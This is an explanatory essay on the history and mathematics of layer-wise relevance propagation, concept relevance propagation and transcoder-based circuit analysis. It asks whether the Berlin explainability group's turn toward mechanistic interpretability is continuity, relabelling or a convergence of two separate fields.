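# How the Berlin Explainability Group Converged with Mechanistic Interpretability after 2023

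## Relevance propagation, mechanistic interpretability and the Berlin group

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining why a neural network gave a particular output. It passes the output backwards through the network, layer by layer, giving each neuron a share in proportion to its contribution, until every pixel or word of the input has a share. A heatmap displays these shares as colours over the input. A team from the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI) and the Technical University of Berlin (TU Berlin) introduced LRP in 2015 and became known for these heatmaps.

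Two of the inventors of LRP, Wojciech Samek and Sebastian Lapuschkin, now publish on transcoders and circuits, which are topics in mechanistic interpretability. This field tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks and took shape at OpenAI and Anthropic. In early December 2026, the papers on the home page of BIFOLD, the Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data, included *Uncovering Hidden Objectives via Transcoder Circuits*, by Elena Golimblevskaia, Ammar Ibrahim, Samek and Lapuschkin. The change may be in the research itself, in what people call it, or in the field around it.

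### Layer-wise relevance propagation

A neural network is a stack of layers, each containing many simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and usually applies a simple non-linear function to the sum, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is the neuron's activation, which becomes an input to neurons in the next layer.

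Suppose a neuron has inputs 1 and 2 and weights 2 and 0.5. The first input contributes 1 × 2 = 2 and the second contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the neuron outputs 3. If this neuron is the whole network, LRP assigns the output a relevance of 3 and divides it between the inputs in proportion to their contributions, giving 2 to the first and 1 to the second. In a linear model such as this one, relevance is input times weight.

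In a deep network most neurons sit somewhere in the middle, and their relevance comes from the layer above. Had the layer above assigned this neuron a relevance of 6, its inputs would receive 4 and 2. An input that feeds several neurons collects a portion from each of them and adds the portions up. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, wrote the basic rule in a form equivalent to this:

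$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hj}} R_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ in the lower layer, $w_{ij}$ is the weight from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ in the layer above, and $R_j$ is the relevance already assigned to neuron $j$. The fraction is neuron $i$'s share of the total input to neuron $j$. Computing an explanation therefore takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network.

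Relevance can also be negative. If the second weight is −0.5 instead of 0.5, the contributions are 2 and −1 and the neuron outputs 1. The rule then gives the first input a relevance of 2 and the second a relevance of −1, so the second input counts as evidence against the output.

In all these cases the relevance of the inputs adds up to the relevance of the neuron above them. This is conservation, the requirement that relevance sums to the same total in every layer, from the network's output down to the pixels. Bach and colleagues (the first author, Sebastian Bach, now publishes as Sebastian Lapuschkin) defined LRP through constraints of this kind and not as a single algorithm, so several different rules can count as LRP. They also warned that conservation alone does not make an explanation meaningful. One of their counterexamples splits the output among the inputs in proportion to the absolute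 size of their contributions. For the neuron with the negative weight, this gives the inputs relevances of 2/3 and 1/3. These sum to 1, as conservation requires, but the second input now appears to support an output that it lowered.

The choice of rule therefore affects the heatmap. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, described a rule that multiplies positive shares by α and negative shares by β, with α − β = 1 to preserve the total. For the neuron with the negative weight, α = 2 and β = 1 give relevances of 2 and −1. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives 1 and 0, which removes the evidence against the output from the heatmap. Samek and colleagues found that α = 2 and β = 1 produced sharp heatmaps for many networks, but that no single rule suits every model and dataset.

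Biases, the constants that many neurons add to their weighted sums, also limit conservation in practice. If the original neuron has a bias of 1, it outputs 4, but its inputs still receive 2 and 1, and the last unit of relevance stays with the bias. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) noted in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that the input relevances match the output exactly only when all biases are zero. Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, also need extra rules for attention and normalisation.

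Sensitivity analysis, an older technique than LRP, measures how much the output would change if an input changed slightly. One common version squares the weights, so for the original neuron it returns 4 and 0.25 whatever the inputs are. LRP takes account of whether a feature is present, so under the basic rule an input of 0 gets no relevance, however large its weight. Samek and colleagues illustrated the difference with a photograph of a scooter. LRP highlighted the scooter, while sensitivity analysis highlighted stretches of empty street, because putting scooter-like shapes there would have raised the score.

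### What a heatmap shows and leaves out

The group's best-known example comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that summarises an image by statistics of its small patches and for which LRP rules also exist. Both scored well on horses. The neural network's heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector heatmap highlighted a copyright watermark in the lower left corner.

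About a fifth of the horse pictures carried such a mark. The organisers had collected the images automatically from Flickr, and according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) neither they nor the participants noticed the marks for many years. Lapuschkin and colleagues tested what the heatmap suggested. When they cut the mark out of horse pictures, the Fisher vector model's score for "horse" fell sharply, while the neural network's hardly changed. When they pasted the mark onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector model's prediction changed from "car" to "horse". They called such models "Clever Hans" predictors, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

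The neural network passed this test, though later retellings often leave that out. For pictures of aeroplanes, however, it relied partly on the artificial padding that fills out an image to a square. The researchers missed this when they inspected heatmaps by hand for all 20 categories. They found it with SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis), which computes heatmaps for a whole dataset and groups similar ones. For the Fisher vector model's horse pictures, SpRAy returned four groups: horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, the mark in upright pictures, and the mark in wide ones. Each heatmap explains a single prediction, so a person who looks through them one at a time can easily miss a pattern that shows up only across many.

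A heatmap also shows where the relevant pixels are, but not what in them matters to the model. The horse heatmap points to the corner with the watermark, but the model could be responding to the lettering, the contrast or merely a sharp edge. The heatmap also doesn't show which of the model's internal components respond to the mark. LRP does compute a relevance for every hidden neuron on the way to the pixels, but *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), a later paper from the Berlin group, observes that people usually discard these scores as a "by-product". The sum over $j$ in the basic rule adds up the portions a neuron receives from all the neurons above it, so the total doesn't show how much each one sent.

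In 2019 the group considered this an acceptable trade-off. Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote that "computing an explanation does not require to understand neurons individually". In the same passage, they wrote that an ideal explanation would extract the whole causal chain from input to output, but that no method could yet do this.

### Mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability tries to find the causal chain. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the term Chris Olah coined in 2020, cites an early definition that compares the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. A trained network resembles the compiled program because anyone who has the file can read every weight without knowing what the weights do together. In its narrow technical sense, the term covers only research that establishes causal mechanisms inside a model, while its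 broad technical sense covers any study of a model's internals. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) takes the narrower view, in which researchers propose internal variables, derive predictions from them, and intervene on the model to test those predictions.

Most of this work concerns transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Transformers alternate between attention heads, which move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are blocks of neurons that transform the information at each token separately.

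Many neurons are hard to interpret individually because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. If a neuron fires for both horses and printed text, a high activation does not reveal which one is in the picture. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposes that this happens because a network can represent more features (roughly, recognisable properties of the input) than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. The features then interfere slightly with one another, but this does little harm as long as few of them occur at once.

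A circuit is a small subnetwork of components and connections that carries out a particular behaviour. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) treats the whole model as a graph, with the embeddings, attention heads, MLPs and outputs as nodes and the flows of information between them as edges. It defines a circuit as a part of that graph that causally contributes to a given output. Saphra and Wiegreffe's example of a mechanism involves induction heads, which help a model continue the sequence "ABABA" with "B". These attention heads search for an earlier "A" and work with other heads that attend to the token after it. Researchers judge a circuit partly by its faithfulness, which here means how closely the subnetwork alone reproduces the full model's performance on the task.

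A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that researchers train because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. It takes a layer's activations, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and converts them into a much longer list in which almost every entry is zero. It then converts the long list back into an approximation of the original activations. The entries of the long list are called sparse features, and researchers hope that each stands for one recognisable thing. Training the SAE does not change the language model. Researchers usually work out what a feature stands for by collecting the inputs that activate it most strongly.

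A transcoder has the same shape and a different target. It receives what goes into an MLP and learns to predict what comes out, so it can stand in for the whole MLP. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) gives the two steps as

$$z = f(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad h' = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

where $h$ is the MLP's input, $z$ is the long sparse list, $h'$ is the predicted output, and the function $f$ and the matrices $W$ and constants $b$ belong to the transcoder. The transcoders in that paper have 163,840 features per layer. A sparse autoencoder describes the state of the model at one point, whereas a transcoder describes a step of computation. This makes transcoders useful for tracing circuits. As *DifFRACT* (2026) explains, on a path that runs only through MLPs the connection between two transcoder features is a fixed number, the same for every input.

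Activation patching is the standard causal test. Researchers replace a component's activation with the value it has on another input and measure how the output changes. Suppose the neuron from the worked example, whose activation is 3, sits inside a larger network. On a second input it receives 0 and 2 instead of 1 and 2, so its activation is 1. To patch it, researchers run the network on the first input again, replace the 3 with the 1, and let the later layers compute as usual. If the output barely changes, the behaviour does not depend much on how that neuron responds to the difference between the two inputs, at least when nothing else is patched. Sparse features can be tested in the same way, by changing a single entry of $z$ and adding the resulting difference, $W_{dec}(z' - z)$, to the MLP's output.

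LRP, by contrast, leaves the run unchanged and calculates each component's share of the output from it. The Ferrari experiment was also an intervention, but it changed the photograph, whereas patching changes activations inside the model.

### The Berlin group

"Berlin group" refers to linked teams at separate institutions. The team at Fraunhofer HHI works on explainability full time. Samek heads the institute's artificial intelligence department and co-leads its Explainable Artificial Intelligence group with Lapuschkin. Fraunhofer HHI lists 26 other members, including Golimblevskaia, Leila Arras, Reduan Achtibat, Maximilian Dreyer and Patrick Kahardipraja.

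The Machine Learning Group at TU Berlin is larger and works on a broader range of subjects. Klaus-Robert Müller, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, holds the chair. TU Berlin's *Research Profile* gives the group's size as more than 50 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, whose topics include molecular simulation and wearable brain sensors. Its explainability researchers include Oliver Eberle, a postdoctoral researcher who works on explanation methods for transformers, and the doctoral researcher Laura Kopf.

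Grégoire Montavon, who also co-wrote the 2015 paper, led research in Müller's group until March 2025. He is now a professor at the Charité, Berlin's university hospital, and leads a BIFOLD research group on explainable machine learning in medicine, according to his BIFOLD profile.

BIFOLD connects these people. Müller is its co-director, and Samek is a BIFOLD fellow, a professor at TU Berlin and a department head at HHI, according to Fraunhofer HHI's *Horses, Airplanes and the Question of What Explainable AI Actually Explains*. Samek's papers can therefore list all three institutions, as the one by Arras and colleagues does.

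Marina Höhne's lab is associated with the Berlin group but not part of it. Höhne took her doctorate at TU Berlin and founded the Understandable Machine Intelligence lab there in 2020. She now heads a department at the Leibniz Institute for Agricultural Engineering and Bioeconomy in Potsdam, and her BIFOLD profile lists her as a junior fellow. Her lab and the Berlin teams study some of the same subjects and have authors in common. In 2024 she, Kopf, Lapuschkin and others published *CoSy*, a method for evaluating textual explanations of neurons.

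## Three accounts of why the two came together

Members of the Berlin group describe their move from heatmaps to neurons and circuits as the continuation of one research programme. A more sceptical account is that researchers went on doing much the same work under a more fashionable name. A third is that the Berlin group and the mechanistic researchers worked apart for years, turned out to need the same calculation, and then began to use each other's tools. The last two accounts come mostly from people writing about interpretability research as a whole, so applying them to the Berlin group takes some inference.

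### One continuous line of research

For Germany's National AI Day in July 2025, Fraunhofer HHI published a short history that divides explainability research into three waves. From 2012 to 2018, researchers explained individual predictions. From 2018 to 2023, they tried to understand how models work internally and which concepts they have learned. Since 2023, they have aimed for what the institute calls holistic understanding, which covers the whole model, its behaviour and its internal representations.

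Each wave includes at least one Berlin method. The first includes LRP. The second includes concept relevance propagation (CRP), which follows relevance through individual neurons, and disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), which does the same for larger structures inside the network. Fraunhofer HHI describes both as extensions of LRP, and a press release on CRP carried by the science news service idw also describes CRP as drawing on LRP. The third includes SemanticLens, a system for describing the function and quality of every neuron in a model. Samek compared the task to documenting an Airbus A340-600, which has more than four million parts. Engineers have to know what each part does and how reliable it is before they can vouch for the aircraft, but nobody has had such records for neurons. The comparison also suggests why a group that began with heatmaps moved on to neurons. A heatmap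 can show that one prediction depended on a watermark, but it gives no assurance about the rest of the model.

In *Artificial intelligence*, an undated essay for the German expert platform Plattform Lernende Systeme, Samek told the same story without the dates and added that the methods of the second wave "form the basis of emerging mechanistic interpretability". The methods he had just named were CRP and activation maximisation, which searches for the input that makes a chosen neuron fire most strongly. The German version, *Künstliche Intelligenz*, has the equally firm "bilden die Grundlage", so the translation did not strengthen the claim.

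"Basis" could mean two things. It could mean that second-wave methods answer two questions that anyone explaining a circuit has to answer, which are what its neurons respond to and how much each one matters. It could also mean that the people who built mechanistic interpretability learned from these methods. The first claim is logical and easy to accept, but it doesn't give the Berlin group a special place, since other researchers were also working out what neurons respond to. The second claim is historical and depends on dates and citations.

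*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) offers some support for the logical reading (XAI means explainable AI). Rabiza, a philosopher of science, works in a tradition that explains why something happens by showing how it happens. Scientists break a system into parts and operations, work out which part performs which operation, and sometimes rebuild the whole as a model. Rabiza lists LRP among the techniques that help break down image classifiers, for example by showing how a face-recognition network divides the job into detecting eyes, ears and noses. He also says that heatmaps alone do not give a complete mechanistic explanation, and that interventions can often confirm whether the patterns they pick out are real features. If he is right, heatmaps and circuits belong to earlier and later stages of one kind of explanation. However, his detailed examples of the later stages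 come from OpenAI and Anthropic.

*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), a paper from TU Berlin, shows the same pattern. It introduces relevance patching, which brings LRP into circuit research. Its introduction describes a single shift from heatmaps to concepts, feature interactions and circuits as models grew more complex. The papers it cites for concepts and interactions all have Berlin authors. For circuits it cites Olah's group and a study of GPT-2 by Kevin Wang and colleagues, so even the group's own account traces the last step to outside researchers.

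Samek was talking about going further than heatmaps before 2023. When TU Berlin appointed him professor in spring 2022, he gave BIFOLD an interview, published as *I want to move beyond purely ‘Explaining’ AI*. He described practical work and did not mention individual neurons or circuits, though in hindsight the title looks like an announcement of mechanistic work. He was using explanations to improve models and make them more robust, and he wanted to develop ways of checking them. His research areas were explainability, neural network compression, and federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. With Müller and Montavon, he planned to extend the group's explanation methods to other tasks, such as clustering and image segmentation.

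In May 2022, Fraunhofer HHI (2022) also announced *xxAI – Beyond Explainable AI*, a book that Samek and Müller edited with four others. It grew out of a workshop at a machine learning conference in 2020, the year Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability". The interview and the book show that the group wanted more than heatmaps well before the two fields came together, but they don't show that it was already moving toward research on circuits.

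### A change of label

Saphra and Wiegreffe supply most of the material for the sceptical account. They distinguish four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability". Two are the technical senses introduced earlier, of which only the narrow one requires a causal claim. The other two are cultural. The narrow one covers whatever the mechanistic interpretability community produces, whatever its methods. This community grew up around AI safety, and many of its members came from outside language research, or outside machine learning altogether, because they feared that language models could threaten human existence. The broad one covers all interpretability research, especially on language models.

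A piece of research can therefore be mechanistic in one sense and not in another. Suppose a computational linguist in 2019 found a neuron that tracks grammatical number and confirmed its role by switching it off. Her paper would meet the narrow technical definition but not the narrow cultural one. A post on an AI safety forum that only described which words activate a neuron would meet the narrow cultural definition but not the technical one.

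Saphra and Wiegreffe quote two posts from 2024 in which Olah explained why he introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability". He wanted to separate his work on circuits from other work of around 2018, notably saliency maps, which are heatmaps that mark the important parts of an input. Many of his colleagues at Google Brain distrusted these maps, and one senior colleague told him that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah hoped that a new name would persuade such people to take a second look. At OpenAI he used it for the aim of understanding "how the weights of a neural network map to algorithms". Saphra and Wiegreffe include the Berlin group's 2015 LRP paper among the saliency methods that dominated computer vision at the time. Olah therefore chose the term partly to distance himself from work like the Berlin group's, so it seems odd at first that the group's own papers use it.

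Some of the distrust came from Berlin. Müller co-wrote one of the sceptical papers that Saphra and Wiegreffe cite, a 2016 study of how noise and distractors affect explanations of neural networks.

The boundary did not last, because mechanistic researchers have since returned to gradient-based attribution, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, and Olah himself now describes "mechanistic interpretability" as an umbrella term for a variety of things. Researchers from other backgrounds could therefore adopt the term without changing what they did, and they had good reasons to. Charities linked to effective altruism have given millions in grants for mechanistic work, student societies at elite universities discuss it over free meals, and the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS) brings newcomers into the field. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe the incentives this way: "Students need advisors.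 Funders need grant recipients." They accuse nobody of bad faith, and they credit the mechanistic community with making interpretability popular.

Saphra and Wiegreffe are writing about researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. Extending their argument to Berlin is an inference, and no critic appears to have made the charge against the Berlin group by name. The argument is also weaker when applied to Berlin. Language researchers had studied neurons, attention heads and causal interventions for years, so Saphra and Wiegreffe can call the mechanistic programme "a direct continuation of the existing field" for them. They regard it as new and important in computer vision, where the Berlin group built its reputation, so the group had less old work to relabel as mechanistic.

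The known facts about the group only partly fit the charge. The relevance patching paper thanks MATS in its acknowledgments for supporting the first author, Farnoush Rezaei Jafari, while she completed the foundational experiments, so the social channel that Saphra and Wiegreffe describe did reach Berlin. But the acknowledgments also name Germany's federal research ministry as the funder of BIFOLD, and relevance patching was a new method, not an old one renamed.

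Samek's public statements don't fit the charge well either. In his essay and in the Fraunhofer HHI history, explainable AI remains the name of the whole field, and the essay describes mechanistic interpretability as growing out of its second wave. His BIFOLD profile, *Prof. Dr. Wojciech Samek*, lists "Interpretable Machine Learning" alongside model compression and computer vision among his research interests, and does not use the word "mechanistic". If he wanted the benefits of the label, he would presumably display it more prominently.

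A loss of funding could provide a cleaner test. Saphra and Wiegreffe expect some of the money for mechanistic interpretability to disappear if the AI safety community loses interest in the field. Researchers who adopted the label for the money would probably then drop it and return to their older vocabulary, while those whose questions had really changed would have less reason to.

### The opposite charge

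Critics have also accused mechanistic researchers of renaming other people's work. Casper (2023), in *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*, wrote that interpretability researchers in the AI safety community had "reinvented, reframed, or renamed several paradigms". He had often heard them advise junior colleagues to start projects instead of spending much time on the existing literature. He had also co-written a survey of methods for understanding the insides of neural networks, in which only one of the 21 subsections was about circuits.

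Casper's most detailed example concerns polysemantic neurons. Since at least 2012, machine learning researchers had studied how several concepts mix in the same neurons, which they called "entanglement". In 2016, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues described words with several meanings as "polysemous" and their numerical representations as in "superposition". Olah's group used closely related words from 2017 to 2020 and, in Casper's view, engaged too little with the earlier research. He acknowledges that the group's later work discussed it much more thoroughly. He argues that, as a result, two groups had been working on the same problem under different names.

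One reader of the post objected that reframing and reinventing are valuable, and that Casper had caricatured the case for them. Another agreed that mechanistic researchers could learn from program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, but thought it far too strong to accuse them of reinventing it.

Saphra and Wiegreffe found the same complaint among language researchers, one of whom greeted a new paper as "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Probing tests whether a simple classifier can read a property, such as a word's grammatical role, from a layer's activations. Saphra and Wiegreffe also pointed out that two other teams had applied activation patching to neural networks in 2020, although Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher, had credited it to a 2022 paper. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, report the mechanistic side's reply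 that its detailed explanations gave deeper insight than earlier work had. They think the quarrel ended well because both communities began to re-examine and combine their methods.

For heatmaps, the charge would be that mechanistic researchers first set their work apart from saliency methods and then rebuilt part of them. Attribution patching, their fast estimate of activation patching, uses gradients much as older heatmap methods did. The two charges could both be true. If so, the older and newer literatures overlapped from the start, and much of the apparent convergence is people noticing that overlap.

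Labels are a poor guide to what researchers do. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched the literature and found that many relevant papers never mention mechanistic interpretability, possibly because their authors didn't know the term or published before it spread. Other researchers now class probing as mechanistic, although it is much older than the field. The number of times Berlin papers use the word is therefore weak evidence of convergence.

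### Two lines that met

The third account requires that the two lines of research were separate and that they arrived at the same mathematics. The separation is well documented. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that until mid-2023 most mechanistic research appeared on blogs and forums, in chat groups or at invitation-only workshops. Some members of the AI safety community opposed publishing it at all because they feared speeding up dangerous AI. Many academics didn't know the community existed. Mechanistic researchers then began to submit to academic conferences, which helps explain why contact grew only after 2023.

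Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the field as a whole similarly in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey whose authors include Saphra. Researchers in language processing and computer vision asked related questions, and sometimes used similar techniques, but treated their work as separate lines of research. As interest in the insides of models grew, these communities converged under the name "mechanistic interpretability".

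On the mathematics, the broadest argument comes from a Harvard team with no members from the Berlin group. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, which first appeared as *Building Bridges, Not Walls*, compare three questions that researchers ask about a model's output. How much did each part of the input contribute? How much did each training example contribute? How much did each internal component contribute? In each case the researcher wants a function that gives every item a score, and only the items differ. Zhang and colleagues show that the methods for all three fall largely into the same few types. For inputs and components, the correspondence looks like this:

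| Technique | Scoring inputs | Scoring components |
|---|---|---|
| Change something and watch the output | Occlusion: cover part of an image with a grey square | Activation patching: replace an activation with its value from another run |
| Use gradients, the rate at which the output responds to small changes | Gradient × input | Attribution patching |
| Fit a simple linear model to the results of many changes | LIME, which includes or leaves out input features | COAR, which switches components off |

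The neuron from the first worked example, with inputs 1 and 2 and weights 2 and 0.5, shows how close the methods in the middle row are. Its gradient with respect to each input is the weight, so gradient × input gives 2 and 1, the same shares as LRP's basic rule. Attribution patching multiplies the gradient by the change in activation. If the patch sets each input to 0, the changes are −1 and −2, and the scores are −1 × 2 = −2 and −2 × 0.5 = −1. For one neuron without a bias, a heatmap method and a circuit method therefore give the same numbers, except that the signs are flipped because patching measures the change in output when an input is removed. In deep networks, gradients become noisy and the methods can give different results.

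Zhang and colleagues do not include LRP in their table of representative methods, but they recommend trying techniques that exist for one of the three questions on the other two. Relevance patching, which Jafari and colleagues published about seven months later, does this with LRP by using a method for scoring inputs to score components. Nanda, who had proposed attribution patching, co-wrote the paper, so it brought together people from the two communities as well as the two techniques. The paper concludes that methods developed for explaining inputs "can be effectively integrated into mechanistic interpretability", which is how one would describe joining two fields that had been separate.

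The most telling evidence comes from a team outside Berlin. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), from the research organisation Transluce and Stanford University, traced circuits through the individual neurons of a language model. They explain in a footnote that they developed the same attribution method as Jafari and colleagues at the same time, and kept the Berlin name for simplicity. One would expect this if circuit researchers had come to need something like LRP, regardless of who developed it.

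The two inventions were not fully independent, though. Arora and colleagues took from LRP its rule for dividing credit when a network multiplies two quantities, citing papers by Berlin researchers. They arrived separately at the use of such rules to find circuits. A few months later, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used relevance patching and credited LRP but took its list of rules from Arora and colleagues, so by then circuit researchers could adopt a Berlin idea without getting the details from a Berlin paper.

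Shared tools are weak evidence for the meeting account if the tools are common. Gradients are used throughout machine learning because networks learn by following them, and Zhang and colleagues concede that some of their parallels are high-level ideas and not specific algorithms. Their categories also leave out sparse autoencoders, which are central to recent circuit work and have no obvious counterpart among heatmap methods. They discuss the opposing view that the three kinds of attribution benefited from developing separately, each with its own motives and good practices, and will do best if they continue to do so. They answer that a common view can still suggest new research. The meeting account depends on the stronger evidence from relevance patching, where researchers on both sides used the same specific rules for the same purpose.

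### Five questions that separate the accounts

Fraunhofer HHI calls LRP the first method to explain the decisions of neural networks systematically, while BIFOLD's summary of the same history calls it "one of the first". Jafari and colleagues trace gradient-based explanation back to a 2010 paper that Müller co-wrote. But the accounts differ over who first explained the insides of networks. Barez and colleagues trace circuit research to the feature visualisation studies that Olah and others published from 2017, which led to the circuits programme of 2020. The CRP paper dates from 2022, so CRP cannot be the historical basis of the first circuits work, although activation maximisation, the other method Samek named, might be. If the Berlin group only relabelled its work, its earlier papers should already contain what later ones call mechanistic. If two lines of research met, they should overlap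 in time and rarely cite each other at first.

The Berlin group began by studying pixels and words, then turned to single neurons, groups of neurons and circuits. The continuity account is strongest if the group developed each of these units of study from the one before. If it instead adopted units that others had built, such as sparse features, that would favour the meeting account. If the group only relabelled its work, the unit should not have changed.

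The two computations agree exactly in the one-neuron example, but they may not in real transformers, which contain attention, normalisation and products of activations that LRP needs special rules to handle. The important questions are whether those rules still work when applied to components instead of inputs, and whether they add anything that circuit researchers could not already get from plain gradients.

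One possible account is that the two came together over what counts as proof. Barez and colleagues set two conditions for mechanistic work: it must deal with a model's internals, and it must support causal claims through interventions. A heatmap fails the first condition because it scores inputs. LRP's scores for hidden neurons meet the first but not the second, unless someone changes the neurons and observes the effect. Even then, Barez and colleagues warn, showing that an intervention changes a behaviour is a much weaker result than identifying the mechanism behind it. The Berlin group already had a habit of testing its explanations, as it did when it pasted a watermark onto a Ferrari. It may have extended that habit to the model's internals on its own, which would be continuity, or adopted activation patching as its standard because circuit researchers already used it, which would be convergence.

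Many mechanistic researchers entered the field because they feared catastrophic risks from AI. Samek writes about catching models that cheat, about whether a skin cancer classifier follows the criteria that doctors use, and about the transparency rules in the European Union's AI Act. The two sides could therefore use the same methods and agree on every calculation but want the results for different purposes.

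## Concept relevance propagation and the move to single neurons

*From "Where" to "What"* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, June 2022) introduced concept relevance propagation (CRP), which follows relevance through chosen neurons inside a network. The team was based at Fraunhofer HHI and included Lapuschkin and Samek. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a revised version in September 2023 as *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*.

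Berlin researchers had already used LRP's scores for hidden neurons to prune networks and remove Clever Hans behaviour, but they had not tried to work out what the neurons represented. CRP was an attempt to do that, so its date matters in deciding who tried it first.

### Following relevance through one neuron

Achtibat and colleagues use the term "message" for each portion of relevance that one neuron passes to another. An ordinary heatmap combines all the messages. In one of their examples, heatmaps for different bird species all highlight the head, and a viewer can't tell whether the beak, the eye or the colour mattered.

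LRP users already avoid one mixture of this kind. A classifier has one output per class, and they start the backward pass from a single output, such as "dog", with all the others set to zero. CRP applies the same mask to hidden layers. The analyst writes down a set of conditions, $\theta$, which lists the neurons that relevance may pass through. In slightly simplified notation, the message from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ in the layer below, for an input $x$, is then

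$$R_{i\leftarrow j}(x\,|\,\theta) = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, m_j\, R_j(x\,|\,\theta)$$

where $z_{ij}/z_j$ is neuron $i$'s share of the input to neuron $j$, as in the basic rule, and $m_j$ is 1 if neuron $j$ meets a condition for its layer and 0 if it doesn't. Without $m_j$, this is the ordinary LRP message. A layer without conditions lets everything through. Conditions in the same layer work like "or", and conditions in different layers work like "and". Choosing "dog" at the output and a fur detector in a hidden layer therefore gives a heatmap of the fur that counted towards "dog".

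Take the neuron from the earlier worked example, with inputs 1 and 2, weights 2 and 0.5 and activation 3, and call it A. Add a second hidden neuron, B, with weights 0 and 1, so its activation is 2. The output neuron has a weight of 2 for A and −1 for B, so it outputs 6 − 2 = 4. LRP gives A a relevance of 6 and B a relevance of −2, and they pass these on as follows:

| Heatmap | Input 1 | Input 2 | Total |
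|---|---|---|---|
| Through A only | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Through B only | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Ordinary LRP | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Input 2 supported the output through A and counted against it through B. These effects cancel in the ordinary heatmap, so input 2 appears to have played no part, but the conditional heatmaps show both.

Conservation still holds, so the total of a neuron's conditional heatmap measures how much that neuron contributed to the prediction. Adding up each neuron's heatmap over a single region shows which neurons mattered there. In a photograph of a stork, the most relevant neurons around the beak responded to red and red-orange, while those around the wing responded to parallel lines and woolly textures.

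The networks in these experiments are convolutional, so each filter responds to the same pattern at every position in the image. The map of its responses is called a channel. Achtibat and colleagues therefore set conditions on whole channels rather than single positions. One backward pass ranks all the channels by relevance, and each conditional heatmap takes one more pass with the mask applied. On a single graphics card, the heatmaps for the most relevant channels took less than a second, and those for all 512 channels in a layer took 8 seconds.

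CRP can also show which channels in a lower layer feed a channel in a higher one. When a network recognised a green anole, a kind of lizard, one channel that responded to lizard heads and legs drew on lower channels for heads, eyes, scales, legs and tube-like shapes. The messages mix again two layers down, so tracing separate paths over several layers takes a further pass for every lower channel researchers want to isolate. Achtibat and colleagues call the result an attribution graph. It resembles a circuit, but it describes one prediction for one image, and the paper's switching-off tests cover channels within a single layer, not whole graphs.

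### Choosing example images by relevance

A conditional heatmap shows where a channel matters but not what it detects. Researchers usually work that out by collecting the images that activate the channel most strongly. Achtibat and colleagues proposed relevance maximisation, which instead ranks images by how much relevance the channel receives when the network makes its prediction.

The small network shows why the two rankings can differ. Suppose its output neuron turns negative sums into zero, as many neurons do, and the inputs are now −1 and 12. A's activation rises from 3 to 4, and B's rises to 12. The output neuron's sum is 8 − 12 = −4, so it outputs 0 and passes down no relevance. Ranking by activation would pick this second pair of inputs as the better example of what A does, while ranking by relevance would pick the first pair, because only there did A contribute to the output.

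Activation and relevance differed in real networks too. One channel of VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, was most active on brightly coloured cars, bananas and artichokes, but most relevant for alligators, limousines and crocodiles. In the top alligator picture, it was the second most relevant channel in its layer, with 5.1% of the total absolute relevance. In the top picture by activation, an ambulance, the channel ranked 27th, with 0.8%. The network apparently used the channel for a coarse, scaly texture, although bananas and artichokes activated it more strongly.

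These are selected cases, but the two methods generally chose different example images, sharing less than 30% on average across the convolutional layers of VGG-16. Relevance maximisation also depends on LRP scoring the hidden neurons correctly, since any error in the scores changes which images appear. Achtibat and colleagues recommend looking at both sets of images because each shows something different about a channel.

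### Spurious cues and a user study

The watermark problem from the Clever Hans study came up again in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs on which many image classifiers are trained. The LRP heatmap for a picture of a safe highlighted a horizontal band with a watermark across it. Several channels were relevant in that band. The images that most activated one of them, channel 361, showed thin white lines such as spider webs and whiskers, so the channel looked harmless. However, the images in which it was most relevant mostly showed written characters.

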